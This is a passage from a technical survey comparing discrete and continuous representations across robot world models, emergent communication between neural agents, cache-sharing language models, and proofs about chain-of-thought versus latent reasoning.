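One-hot codes treat all values as equally different, which suits keys and doors but not the angle of a robot's knee. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, built a discrete state for simulated robots that keeps nearby values close together. It has 512 dimensions, each with two channels, one limited to five levels and the other to three. The rounding rule for a channel with L levels is

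round(⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(x)),

after which they rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the encoder outputs 0.6 for the five-level channel and −0.9 for the three-level one, the code is (0.5, −1). Each dimension has 15 possible codes, so the state can carry about 2,000 bits, more than 12 times as much as DreamerV2's z. The codebook is a fixed grid and needs no training of its own. The model learns to predict the next code as a classification problem, drawing samples with Gumbel-softmax, and it doesn't reconstruct its observations.

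Scannell and colleagues compared versions of this model on 20 tasks. With the same squared-error loss, the version with a discrete state learned from less experience than the one with a continuous state. Drawing random samples during training improved the discrete version further, while switching to a classification loss without sampling did not. Sampling did not reliably help continuous states. Gaussian and mixture-of-Gaussian versions sometimes improved results on locomotion but did much worse on manipulation. The mixture could also represent several distinct futures, so its poor results are evidence that this ability alone does not explain the advantage of categorical states.

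They also compared writing the codes as grid coordinates, as one-hot vectors, and as single numbers giving each code's position in a list. The agent failed to learn at all when the network that predicts the next state received one-hot vectors or list positions. When only the networks for reward, value and action received them, one-hot vectors needed as much experience as coordinates, except on a walking humanoid. They were slower to train, with inputs of 7,680 entries compared with 1,024 for coordinates. List positions did worse on several tasks, probably because a single number cannot preserve order along two channels.

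The grid is ordered to match the physical quantities, unlike the entries of a learned codebook, which have no particular order. This may explain the apparent contradiction with Meyer and colleagues, whose dense codes did badly. The best form for a discrete state seems to depend on whether it represents categories or amounts.

The main continuous alternative is *TD-MPC2* (2023), which divides its state vector into groups and applies a softmax to each, so that every group contains positive numbers that add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, a group of (2, 0, −1) becomes roughly (0.84, 0.11, 0.04), whereas selecting only the largest entry would give (1, 0, 0). The softmax pushes the state toward sparsity without forcing each group to select a single entry, and *TD-MPC2* describes it as essential to stable training.

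Scannell and colleagues' discrete-state agent generally matched TD-MPC2 across 80 control tasks and did better on the hardest ones, which involve simulated dogs and humanoids. Both agents beat DreamerV3, which also has a discrete state, and Scannell and colleagues attribute this to DreamerV3's need to reconstruct observations. When they put their codebook state into TD-MPC2, its performance improved. This is a better test of the discrete state, because the three agents differ in many other ways. A hard discrete state with random transitions also beat a soft one in otherwise similar agents.

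When the agent plans, however, it replaces each predicted code with the average of all the codes, weighted by their probabilities, because random draws would make the plans noisy. This average can lie between valid codes, and the agent doesn't round it to one, but this does little harm when the codes are ordered. The benefit of discreteness in this agent must therefore come mostly from training.

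### Continuous models that match or beat discrete ones

Newer continuous world models no longer predict a single bell curve. Many use flow matching, in which a network starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into a prediction. Different noise can lead to quite different predicted futures, so the method can in principle represent both outcomes when an enemy may turn either way.

In *Orbis*, Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025) compared continuous and discrete states for predicting driving videos and found a clear advantage for continuous states. They built one image encoder that could output either vectors or codebook entries, and trained a world model on each. The continuous model had a Fréchet Video Distance of 246 and the discrete one 533, where lower scores mean the generated videos are statistically closer to real ones. With two simpler encoders, the continuous model's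 score barely changed, while the discrete model's rose above 1,200. At each location, the discrete model repeated the previous frame's token about 45 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in real video, and it missed small motions. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found a similar weakness in codes for actions, where quantized codes represented complex actions poorly but sparse or noisy continuous codes could capture them.

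Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Visual Fidelity* that the encoder in *Orbis* loses visual detail when it quantizes, which makes it hard to tell whether the discrete model was worse at predicting or only at rendering images. They avoided this problem by using a small version of Pac-Man, in which 2,401 tokens can represent every possible image patch exactly. They tested both categorical and continuous prediction, each with frames generated patch by patch and all at once.

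Every model learned the maze and Pac-Man's own movements almost perfectly. They differed on the ghosts, which moved at random. After a fifth of the training budget, the patch-by-patch categorical model, always choosing the most probable token, followed the rules at every step in about 86 percent of 64-step sequences. The continuous models did worse, and their ghosts sometimes disappeared, but the patch-by-patch continuous model slowly closed the gap with more training.

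Parisot and colleagues converted every continuous prediction to the nearest valid colors before feeding it back, so rounding between frames can't explain this difference, though it may explain the one in Altabaa and colleagues' looped transformers. A more likely explanation is that a network learns a choice among a few outcomes more easily when it outputs a list of probabilities.

A model can also follow the rules and still predict the wrong probabilities. When Parisot and colleagues compared predicted ghost positions with their true probabilities, both continuous models had an error of about a third on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch-by-patch categorical model, now drawing its tokens at random, did slightly better at 0.30, but the whole-frame categorical model did far worse at 0.67. In a 3D maze with bouncing balls, categorical models did better with little training compute and continuous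 ones nearly caught up with more, though this experiment used a single training run per model. Codes that lost visual detail did no consistent harm over long sequences, but the maze has only flat colors, and a driving model needs the fine detail that such codes discard.

The Dreamer line has returned to continuous states. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which compresses video into continuous vectors and predicts them with a method related to flow matching. To keep small errors from building up, it predicts clean vectors directly and adds light noise to the past frames it reads. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, which it did in 0.7 percent of hour-long episodes. A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier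 model. These results show that a strong world model no longer needs discrete states, but they can't show that continuous states are better, because so much else changed from DreamerV3, including the size and the architecture.

### Imagined steps and reasoning steps

Imagining a future resembles reasoning because the network runs for many steps without new evidence, and each step depends on the one before. In both, the network may have to select one of several possibilities and stay consistent with it. Discrete states seem to help most with this, and in Pac-Man they gave little advantage where only one outcome was possible. If that carries over to reasoning, discreteness should matter more for choosing between approaches to a problem than for calculating a sum.

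The training signal is very different, though. A world model can compare each prediction with the next recorded frame, while a language model that reasons in vectors has no record of the correct next vector and often has only the final answer to learn from. Steps in a world model also cover fixed intervals of time and follow the order of events in the environment, whereas a language model can go back to an assumption, check a result twice or skip ahead as it reasons.

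World models are also unusually easy to inspect. DreamerV2 and Dreamer 4 both decode states into images, so people can watch an imagined future whether the states are discrete or continuous. A model's hidden state halfway through a proof has no matching image, so a decoder for it would need another target, such as text.

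## Languages that agents invent, and continuous channels between agents

Language models learn to reason in language that people had already developed, while researchers in emergent communication study how networks develop a code of their own. They train two or more networks, called agents, on a game that the agents can win only by exchanging messages. The agents are given symbols that have no meaning at first, and the researchers study the code that emerges during training. These experiments test a common argument for discrete symbols, that a code made of reusable parts helps a system handle new combinations. Some also compare symbols with vectors as messages.

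### The referential game

The standard task is the referential game, a version of the signaling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One agent, the speaker, sees an object and sends a message. The other, the listener, receives the message and has to pick that object from several. A correct choice earns both agents a reward, regardless of how the message is built, and training makes the behavior that led to the reward more probable.

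*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the possible codes with four objects and two-letter messages.

| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Blue box | aa | ba |
| Red box | ba | aa |
| Blue circle | ab | ab |
| Red circle | bb | bb |

Both codes give every object its own message, so agents using either one can win every round. In the compositional code, the first letter always stands for the color and the second for the shape. In the arbitrary code, the second letter still stands for the shape, but "b" as the first letter means blue for a box and red for a circle. If a green box appears for the first time and the speaker calls it "ca", a listener that knows the compositional code can work out that "cb" is a green circle, while a listener that knows the arbitrary code has no basis for inferring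 this.

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, the correlation between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their messages are. For the meanings, one can count the attributes that differ, and for the messages, the letters one must change, insert or delete to turn one into the other. In the compositional code, the two distances agree for all six pairs of objects, so the similarity is 1. In the arbitrary code, a red box and a blue circle differ in both attributes but their messages differ in only one letter, and the correlation over all six pairs is −0.5. (Ren and colleagues print it as 0.5, without the minus sign.)

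Of the 24 unambiguous codes for these four objects, 8 are compositional. The share falls quickly as the number of objects grows. With two attributes of eight values each, and messages of two letters from an alphabet of eight, Ren and colleagues' formulas give about 3.3 billion compositional codes out of roughly 10⁸⁹ unambiguous ones. Agents that picked a code at random would almost never pick a compositional one, so something in the training or the task has to favor it.

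### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tried to bring about compositional codes by restricting what the agents could say and remember. In their game, one agent sees an object with a color, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. The other can't see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as color and shape. It asks two one-symbol questions and gets a one-symbol answer to each. The agents trained on 80 percent of the 64 objects and were tested on the rest. In all three settings, which varied the restrictions, they played almost perfectly on the training objects.

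| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers first round | Both attributes right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a serial number for the object. This fails on a new object because the agents have not agreed on a number for it. The agents also did not develop a compositional code when the answerer had 12 symbols, enough for one per attribute value. The questioner put the whole request into its first question, and the answerer used pairs of symbols whose meaning depended on the request and the round.

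A compositional code appeared only in the last setting, where one question symbol came to mean "color?", another "shape?" and the third "style?". This setting nearly forces that result, because two answers from four symbols make 16 messages, exactly the number of value pairs for any two attributes, and an answerer without memory can respond only to the object and the current question. Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The test covered only about 13 objects.

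### Capacity in the channel and in the network

A code can be compact because it uses few bits per message or because it is simple enough for a small network to learn, and these two goals conflict. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five shapes in five colors. Numbering all 25 combinations takes 5 bits, but the network has to memorize 25 entries. A compositional code, which encodes shape and color separately, takes 6 bits (3 for each) but has only 10 entries to memorize.

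They expected compositional codes to appear only in networks of intermediate size, because smaller ones would fail to learn any code and larger ones would memorize the training examples. They used objects with six attributes of ten values each, which makes a million combinations. One network compressed each object into a string of 19 to 25 bits, and another reconstructed the object from the string. Distinguishing a million objects takes at least 20 bits, but a code that gives each attribute its own bits needs 24, or four per attribute. They trained networks with about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters, with ten runs for each combination of network size and string length.

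To measure compositionality, Resnick and colleagues found the best assignment of bits to attributes and calculated how uncertain each attribute remained once its own bits were known. The result, called residual entropy, is 0 for a perfectly compositional code and 1 for a code in which the assigned bits give no information about their attributes.

Resnick and colleagues found the lower end of the expected range but not the upper one. The smallest networks succeeded only when the string was long enough for a compositional code. Larger networks could succeed with fewer bits, so their codes were not fully compositional. Even large networks rarely memorized the training data, and most generalized well. In one exception, a network with 971,400 parameters and 24 bits scored 100 percent on its training data and 0 percent on new combinations. Cutting the number of attributes to four did not reveal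 an upper limit either. They suggest that the networks may still have been too small to memorize so many objects, or that this kind of network may favor compositional codes anyway.

These results suggest that a tight bottleneck does not always make a code compositional. A small network favors compositional codes because they are the only ones it can learn. But a narrow channel can prevent a fully compositional code, which needed strings of at least 24 bits in this experiment.

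### Generalization without compositionality

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) tested whether agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations of attributes. To rule out lucky guesses, they made the listener name every attribute of the object instead of choosing among candidates. Objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and a tenth of the combinations appeared only in the test. The researchers counted only pairs of agents that had learned the training objects almost perfectly.

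The variety of objects mattered most. With two attributes of ten values each, accuracy on new combinations was zero, while with 100 values each it was nearly perfect. A larger world also supplies more training examples, so a further test used the same number of examples, 10,000, from each of three worlds with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute. Each value of one attribute then appeared with about 100, 71 and 50 values of the other, and accuracy on new combinations was 92.7, 66.7 and 22.8 percent, respectively. Agents seem to learn that color and shape are separate when they see each color with many shapes.

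Chaabouni and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure of compositionality, positional disentanglement, which tests whether each position in the message is about a single attribute:

posdis = average over positions of (I₁ − I₂) / H.

Here H is the entropy of the symbol in that position, I₁ is the largest amount of information the symbol carries about any single attribute, and I₂ is the second largest. In the example with boxes and circles, the compositional code scores 1. The arbitrary code scores 0.5 because its second letter is enough to identify the shape, but its first letter alone gives no information about either attribute.

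Codes that generalized better were not more compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation between generalization and any of their three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting they studied closely, codes with more than 98 percent accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity. But of all the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 percent reached at least 80 percent accuracy on new combinations, compared with only 11 percent of those with topographic similarity above 0.5. Topographic similarity, the field's standard measure, is therefore a poor guide to whether a code will generalize.

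Two discrete codes each used three symbols to describe two attributes, with over 99 percent accuracy. In the first, the third symbol mostly identified one attribute and the second symbol the other, while the first symbol resolved ambiguous cases. When the experimenters scrambled everything except the third symbol, the listener still identified the corresponding attribute correctly 89 percent of the time. In the second code, every symbol carried some information about both attributes, and scrambling any one symbol reduced accuracy on either attribute to 31 percent or less. A person could partly decode the first code by studying one symbol at a time, but not the second, so being discrete and accurate was not enough to make a code readable.

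Compositional codes did help new listeners learn. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs of agents that already generalized well, froze the speaker and trained new listeners from scratch. The more compositional the code, the faster new listeners learned it. The correlation was 0.87 for listeners of the original design, 0.71 for much smaller ones, and 0.35 for a different type of network. They also handled new combinations better when the code was more compositional.

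### Passing a code from learner to learner

If compositional codes are easier to learn, a code passed through many new learners should become more compositional over time. Linguists proposed this as an explanation for the structure of human language long before anyone tested it in modern neural networks. In iterated learning, each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) surveys two decades of this work. Using simulations and experiments with people, *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015) attributes structure to a trade-off between learning, which favors codes that are simple to describe, and communication, which favors codes that can distinguish many things. A code shaped only by learning could use one word for everything, and one shaped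 only by communication could be any unambiguous list of words.

Ren and colleagues adapted the method to neural agents playing a referential game with 64 objects. Each generation has three phases:

1. A new speaker trains briefly on object-message pairs from the previous generation, and a new listener then trains with that speaker.
2. The two play the game together and both learn from the rewards, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
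3. The speaker names the objects, and its messages become the training data for the next generation.

The first phase works best at an intermediate length. When Ren and colleagues trained a speaker on an irregular code, its messages at first became more regular than the code it was learning, and only later reproduced the irregularities. Stopping early therefore passes on a slightly more regular code, and these small gains add up over 80 generations. With 2,000 rounds of initial training for the speaker, topographic similarity averaged 0.94 over the last ten generations. It was 0.20 with 100 rounds, when the speaker learned too little from its predecessor, and 0.84 with 8,000.

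The next table shows how often the listener picked the right object when that object had not appeared in training.

| Agents replaced each generation | 8 objects held out | 16 held out | 32 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 59.8% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| Both | 84.7% | 75.5% | 55.8% |

All four versions scored about 94 percent or more on the training objects. Topographic similarity correlated closely with accuracy on new objects (0.93), which seems to contradict Chaabouni and colleagues' results. The number of training objects may explain the difference. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents generalized without compositional codes when trained on thousands of varied objects, and failed completely with 100. Ren and colleagues' agents had at most 64, too few to learn the attributes from variety alone, so they may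 have depended more on a regular code. Ren and colleagues also varied the codes by changing the amount of initial training, which could have affected similarity and accuracy separately.

Replacing learners doesn't always produce a compositional code. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) tested codes for the numbers of two kinds of object, using three input formats. Compositional codes developed when the input listed the two numbers separately, and largely regular ones when it was an image, but not when the input was a mixed bag of objects. Most other studies of this kind give agents each attribute as a separate part of the input, so the experimenters have already divided the world into the parts the code is supposed to name.

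Adding more agents is not a substitute for replacing them. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) tested larger populations, along with larger datasets and harder tasks, and found that with suitable controls, a larger population by itself brought no special benefit. Researchers had expected larger groups of networks to develop more structured languages, because larger human communities tend to do so.

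Imitation within a population can still help agents develop shared conventions. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents that both spoke and listened learned to communicate about photographs of faces, and some also imitated their partners' messages. Moderate imitation raised the measure of shared conventions from 68 to 83 percent, while the success rate fell only from 98.6 to 97.4 percent. Full imitation raised the measure to 87 percent but reduced success to 89 percent. A shared convention need not be compositional, however, since a whole population can agree on an arbitrary list.

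### Which pressures make a code compositional

Discreteness alone doesn't make a code compositional, since all the codes described so far are discrete and many are not compositional. Narrowing the channel has mixed effects. In Kottur and colleagues' experiments, small vocabularies helped only when combined with memory loss, and in Resnick and colleagues' experiments, the shortest strings made full compositionality impossible. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents could not learn their training objects without spare capacity. In the larger worlds, they needed on average about six times as many possible messages as objects, and capacity beyond that did not harm generalization, though it reduced topographic similarity.

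Training agents on varied inputs makes their code generalize, but the code may still be impossible to read. The evidence is strongest for replacing old learners with new ones, provided that each learner trains only briefly on the old code and the code must still work in the game. Rita, Tallec and colleagues (2022) treat the shortcomings of invented languages as a problem of overfitting in *Emergent Communication*, which is consistent with this evidence. Two agents that talk only to each other can adapt to each other's quirks, but a newcomer learning the code from a few examples can't rely on those quirks.

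Human language has passed through many generations of such learners, and a language model learns the result from its training text. When a model develops private symbols for its own reasoning, no new learners have to learn them. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect such symbols to be compositional just because they are discrete.

### Continuous messages between vision networks

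*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* provides the most detailed comparison between discrete and continuous messages. The experimenters added small trainable layers for sending and receiving messages to seven frozen image-recognition networks. The listener had to find the speaker's image among 64, so a random guess would be right 1.6 percent of the time. A continuous message was a vector of 16 or 64 numbers, and a discrete one was a single symbol from a vocabulary of 256, trained with Gumbel-softmax.

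The agents also took two harder tests without further training. One used images of kinds of object absent from the communication training. In the other, the listener had to pick the right image from 32 of the same kind of object, such as magpies, where chance is 3.1 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Agents | 16 numbers | 64 numbers | 1 of 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
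| Familiar classes | Same network | 99.3 | 98.6 | 78.2 |
| Familiar classes | Two different networks | 95.3 | 99.2 | 71.1 |
| Familiar classes | All seven, trained together | 96.8 | 98.2 | 62.4 |
| New classes | Same network | 90.5 | 94.8 | 43.2 |
| New classes | Two different networks | 62.9 | 82.2 | 29.1 |
| New classes | All seven, trained together | 72.2 | 72.2 | 25.8 |
| A single class | Same network | 47.2 | 47.4 | 13.2 |
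| A single class | Two different networks | 31.0 | 48.6 | 16.0 |
| A single class | All seven, trained together | 34.7 | 36.5 | 8.9 |

Agents using discrete messages were less accurate in every row than those using continuous ones, and they lost more accuracy on new classes. For agents with the same network, accuracy fell by 35 points with symbols and by 9 with 16 numbers. On new images, continuous messages of 64 numbers usually did as well as messages of 16 or better, although the experimenters had expected the tighter limit to help.

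The channels had very different capacities, since one of 256 symbols carries at most 8 bits. This limits the score because the speaker doesn't know which other images the listener will see. Even if the speaker used all 256 symbols equally often, at least one of the 63 wrong images would share the right image's symbol about 22 percent of the time. The listener would then have to guess among the matching images, which limits accuracy to about 89 percent overall. With 8,192 symbols, the limit rises above 99 percent, but the jointly trained agents still scored only 78.5 percent on familiar classes and 35.2 percent on new ones. Limited capacity therefore explains part of the gap at 256 symbols but very little of it at 8,192.

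Several results support the experimenters' suspicion that the blocked error gradient caused most of the problem. When they replaced Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE, a method that learns only from the final reward, accuracy was 5.6 percent with 256 symbols and fell to 2.2 percent with 8,192. Accuracy never rose above chance with messages of up to ten symbols, even though these can carry far more information.

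They also tried a nearly discrete channel of 16 numbers, which uses grouped softmaxes like those in TD-MPC2 and lets gradients through. On familiar classes, this raised accuracy to 84.4 percent for agents with the same network and 82.2 percent for those with different ones, but the seven jointly trained networks stayed at 62.7 percent. All three results are well below those of ordinary vectors, so blocked gradients probably don't explain the whole gap. The experiment shows that discrete messages are hard to learn from scratch in this setting, but not how a well-trained discrete code of equal capacity would perform.

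The continuous code was also easy for newcomers to learn. When the experimenters froze the existing agents and added one with a different vision network, the newcomer reached at least 90 percent accuracy in every run with 64 numbers. Four other types of network exceeded 95 percent after a single pass through the training data. Newcomers also learned the discrete code quickly, in 5 passes compared with 23 for training a whole population from scratch, but with lower accuracy. A code therefore doesn't have to be discrete to be easy to pass on. These networks had an advantage, however, because nearly all had learned to recognize objects in the same collection of images and probably represented them in similar ways.

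People could also interpret some of the continuous messages. The experimenters trained a sparse autoencoder on messages from one pair of agents. This kind of network breaks each vector into a few features from a long list. One feature corresponded to black dogs on white backgrounds, including dogs of different breeds and a drawing of a dog. In photographs of scenes, it corresponded to dark objects against snow or tablecloths, so its meaning depended partly on the kind of image.

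### Charging for information

A fixed vocabulary sets a hard limit on what a message can carry. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, instead gave the agents a penalty for every bit they used. Their method, VQ-VIB, combines a codebook with random noise. The speaker turns its input into the mean and spread of a bell curve, draws a vector from it, and sends the nearest codebook entry. Training maximizes

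λᵤ × U − λᵢ × E[d(x, x̂)] − λ꜀ × I(X; C).

U is the agents' success at the task. The second term penalizes the error d when a decoder reconstructs the speaker's input x from the message, and the third penalizes the information I that messages carry about inputs. The three λ's weight the terms. The second term pushes the agents to include more in a message than the current task requires, while the third discourages them from using more distinctions than they need.

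In a game where the speaker guided the listener to a landmark, rewarding accurate reconstruction made training faster. Penalizing information more heavily made messages simpler but reduced success, with both continuous and discrete channels. At the same complexity, VQ-VIB was more successful than the other discrete methods, including one that sent ordinary one-hot symbols.

Tucker and colleagues then had agents communicate about color samples from a survey of 110 human languages. As the researchers increased the penalty on the information in messages, neighboring categories such as yellow and orange merged, and the agents passed through a range of vocabularies close to the theoretical optimum for their complexity. The researchers needed this whole range to match each human language well. Distances between VQ-VIB's codebook vectors also closely followed perceived differences between colors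 (r² = 0.97, against 0.76 for one-hot symbols). Discrete messages can therefore encode which meanings are similar, as the ordered codes in Scannell and colleagues' robot models also do.

### Language models that exchange internal states

Language models already share a discrete code, text, when they start to cooperate, so they avoid the training problem that held back the vision networks. This makes text much harder for a continuous channel to outperform. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), one model sends another its key-value cache, the stored vectors that attention reads, instead of a written message. A trained network converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and merges it with the receiver's own. The receiver then writes its answer as usual.

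This raised average accuracy by 8.5 to 10.5 percent over the individual models and by about 3 to 5 percent over the same models communicating in text. Responses were also about twice as fast on average. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, communicating in text accounts for about 5.5 points of the improvement, which is more than half. The sender's written message evidently contains much of what the receiver needs, even though the cache has far greater raw capacity.

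Sending the cache is faster mainly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. A transformer can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, but it has to generate new ones one at a time, so sending the cache saves more time when the message would have been long.

Exchanging caches once also differs from reasoning in vectors over many steps. The receiver gets the sender's interpretation of the input, so at most the layers of both models run in sequence before the next written word. The gains are evidence that caches contain useful information that a written message leaves out, but they don't show that a long chain of thought would work better in vectors. Agents passing caches back and forth many times would be a closer test of that.

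Text is also easier to use with a new model. A converter trained for one sender and one receiver doesn't automatically work for other models. Connecting every pair of ten models in both directions would take 90 separate converters, whereas all ten can already read the same text. A common continuous code might remove the need for separate converters, as it did for the seven vision networks, but those networks only had to identify an image. Language models would need shared vectors for everything they now express in words.

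## What each medium can compute, and how errors build up

Whether a long chain of vectors can compute more than a long chain of words is partly a mathematical question. Several proofs describe what an idealized transformer could compute in each medium with the best possible weights, but they don't show that training would find those weights.

### Why extra steps help

Suppose five different cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them many times. The natural way to find the final order is to follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this for a long list, because it has the same number of layers for ten thousand swaps as for ten. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites earlier proofs that such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can compute.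 Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that tracking the cups is outside TC⁰.

If the model writes down the order after every swap, each step only has to apply one swap to the latest order, which a fixed number of layers can do. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that t written steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The table shows what can be computed with different numbers of steps for an input of length n.

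| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path of arrows connects two points |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

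The proofs let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. The constructions behind the last three rows also assume small changes to the standard architecture and idealized attention, which averages some positions equally and ignores the rest. The limit in the first row has held up well. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place models without written steps inside TC⁰.

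This argument also holds when the steps are not words, because a model that feeds back its hidden state can start each pass from the result of the previous one.

### Fewer rounds with wider vectors

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a problem as a graph of operations. Its size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous one's result. The expression ((3 + 5) × (9 − 2)) + ((4 × 2) − (6 ÷ 3)) has a size of seven and a depth of three, because four operations can happen at once, then two, then one. A text model that writes one result at a time needs about seven steps. A latent model can hold several results in its vectors, so it needs about three rounds.

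They proved that this holds in general, for both continuous thoughts and looped transformers. With a number of rounds proportional to log n, latent models can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class solved by circuits whose depth also grows with log n. Text models with the same number of steps stay within TC⁰. There are only polynomially many strings of log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a constant-depth circuit could examine all of them in parallel, and writing one out adds no power. The same gap of one level appears for every higher power of log n. Latent models therefore have a strict advantage if each level contains problems that the level below doesn't, which is widely believed but unproved.

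In the proofs, vectors can become wider as the input grows, and each input length can have a different model. In the construction for graphs of operations, the latent model also needs more parameters than the text model, by a factor proportional to the size of the graph. It saves time the way a computer with more processors does. But extra width can't fully explain the gap between TC¹ and TC⁰, because text models in that theorem can have equally wide vectors.

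The comparison counts rounds, but a round of looping takes more computation than generating a token because the model recomputes every position. Xu and Sato argue that the two take a similar amount of time, since generating text leaves much of the hardware idle while stored data loads.

Their experiments used looped transformers, which they found easier to train than continuous thoughts. One task, similar to tracking the cups, was to combine a sequence of 64 rearrangements. The looped model scored 0.8 percent with four loops and 100 percent with six, the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items in pairs. The text model scored 0.8 percent with 16 steps and 100 percent with 32. On graph connectivity, the looped model reached 99 percent after six loops, while the text model reached 88.2 percent after 32 steps and 100 percent after 64. Latent reasoning needed fewer steps on both tasks, but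 text was just as accurate when given enough steps.

### Where sampling gives text an advantage

Some problems involve counting solutions, such as the settings of four variables that make the formula "A and B, or C and not D" true. With hundreds of variables, there are too many settings to check, but a well-designed random sampling method can estimate the number of solutions to within any chosen percentage.

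A text model can run a randomized method because it draws tokens at random as it reasons. In Xu and Sato's definition, latent reasoning is deterministic until the model produces an output token. They prove that text reasoning can approximate some counts and sample from some distributions that latent reasoning can't. In their experiments on sampling valid colorings of a graph, a text model covered the possibilities more evenly than a looped model, which favored a smaller set.

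The proof assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomized approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many complexity theorists believe that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart. If they are right, the assumption is false and the theorem gives text no advantage. The advantage also comes from randomness, not words, so the theorem would not cover a latent model that added random noise to its vectors. For problems with a definite answer, Xu and Sato cite a proof that a looped transformer can do anything that deterministic text can, in the same number of steps.

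### Searching a graph with one vector

Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether one can get from one node of a network to another by following arrows. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the model has to identify which of two nodes is reachable. For example, in a graph with seven nodes and the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→D, the model might have to identify whether F or G is reachable from A.

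A text model names one node at a time, so at A it has to choose between B and C. If it chooses C, it writes C, E, F and finishes in three steps. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. A continuous thought can hold all the nodes reached so far. The lowercase letters below are the nodes' embeddings, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

| Step | Nodes reached | Continuous thought |
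|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | a |
| 1 | A, B, C | (a + b + c) / √3 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (a + b + c + d + e) / √5 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | (a + b + c + d + e + f) / √6 |

Two layers are enough for each step. The first gathers the start and end of each arrow into one position. The second compares the current thought with the start of every arrow by taking the dot product of the two vectors. After step 1, this product is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for b and 0 for g, so the model follows B→D and ignores G→D. It adds the end nodes of the matching arrows to the thought. A feed-forward network then removes every node whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal. After step 3, the thought contains F but not G, which answers the question.

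Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve any such problem in about D steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes. The best result they knew of for text with a fixed number of layers requires on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. If a graph has 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, these come to roughly 10 steps and 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

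However, the figure for text comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's general simulation of a computer, and a method that needs fewer steps may exist. Zhu and colleagues leave open how many steps text needs. The proved limit is much weaker than that figure, since it shows only that a number of steps proportional to log n is too few, under a standard conjecture. The theorem therefore shows that vectors can search quickly, but not that text has to be slow.

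The construction also needs very wide vectors, because it gives every token in the vocabulary its own perpendicular direction in each of three blocks. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires more than 300,000 numbers per vector. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular directions would allow narrower vectors.

*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much width its method of parallel exploration needs. The task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A text model has to commit to one sign at a time, whereas the paper's one-layer construction keeps every possible running total in its own pair of coordinates. This keeps the number of steps small only by letting the width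 grow exponentially. A list of n numbers takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 2 coordinates, which is 21 for three numbers and about 2.1 million for twenty.

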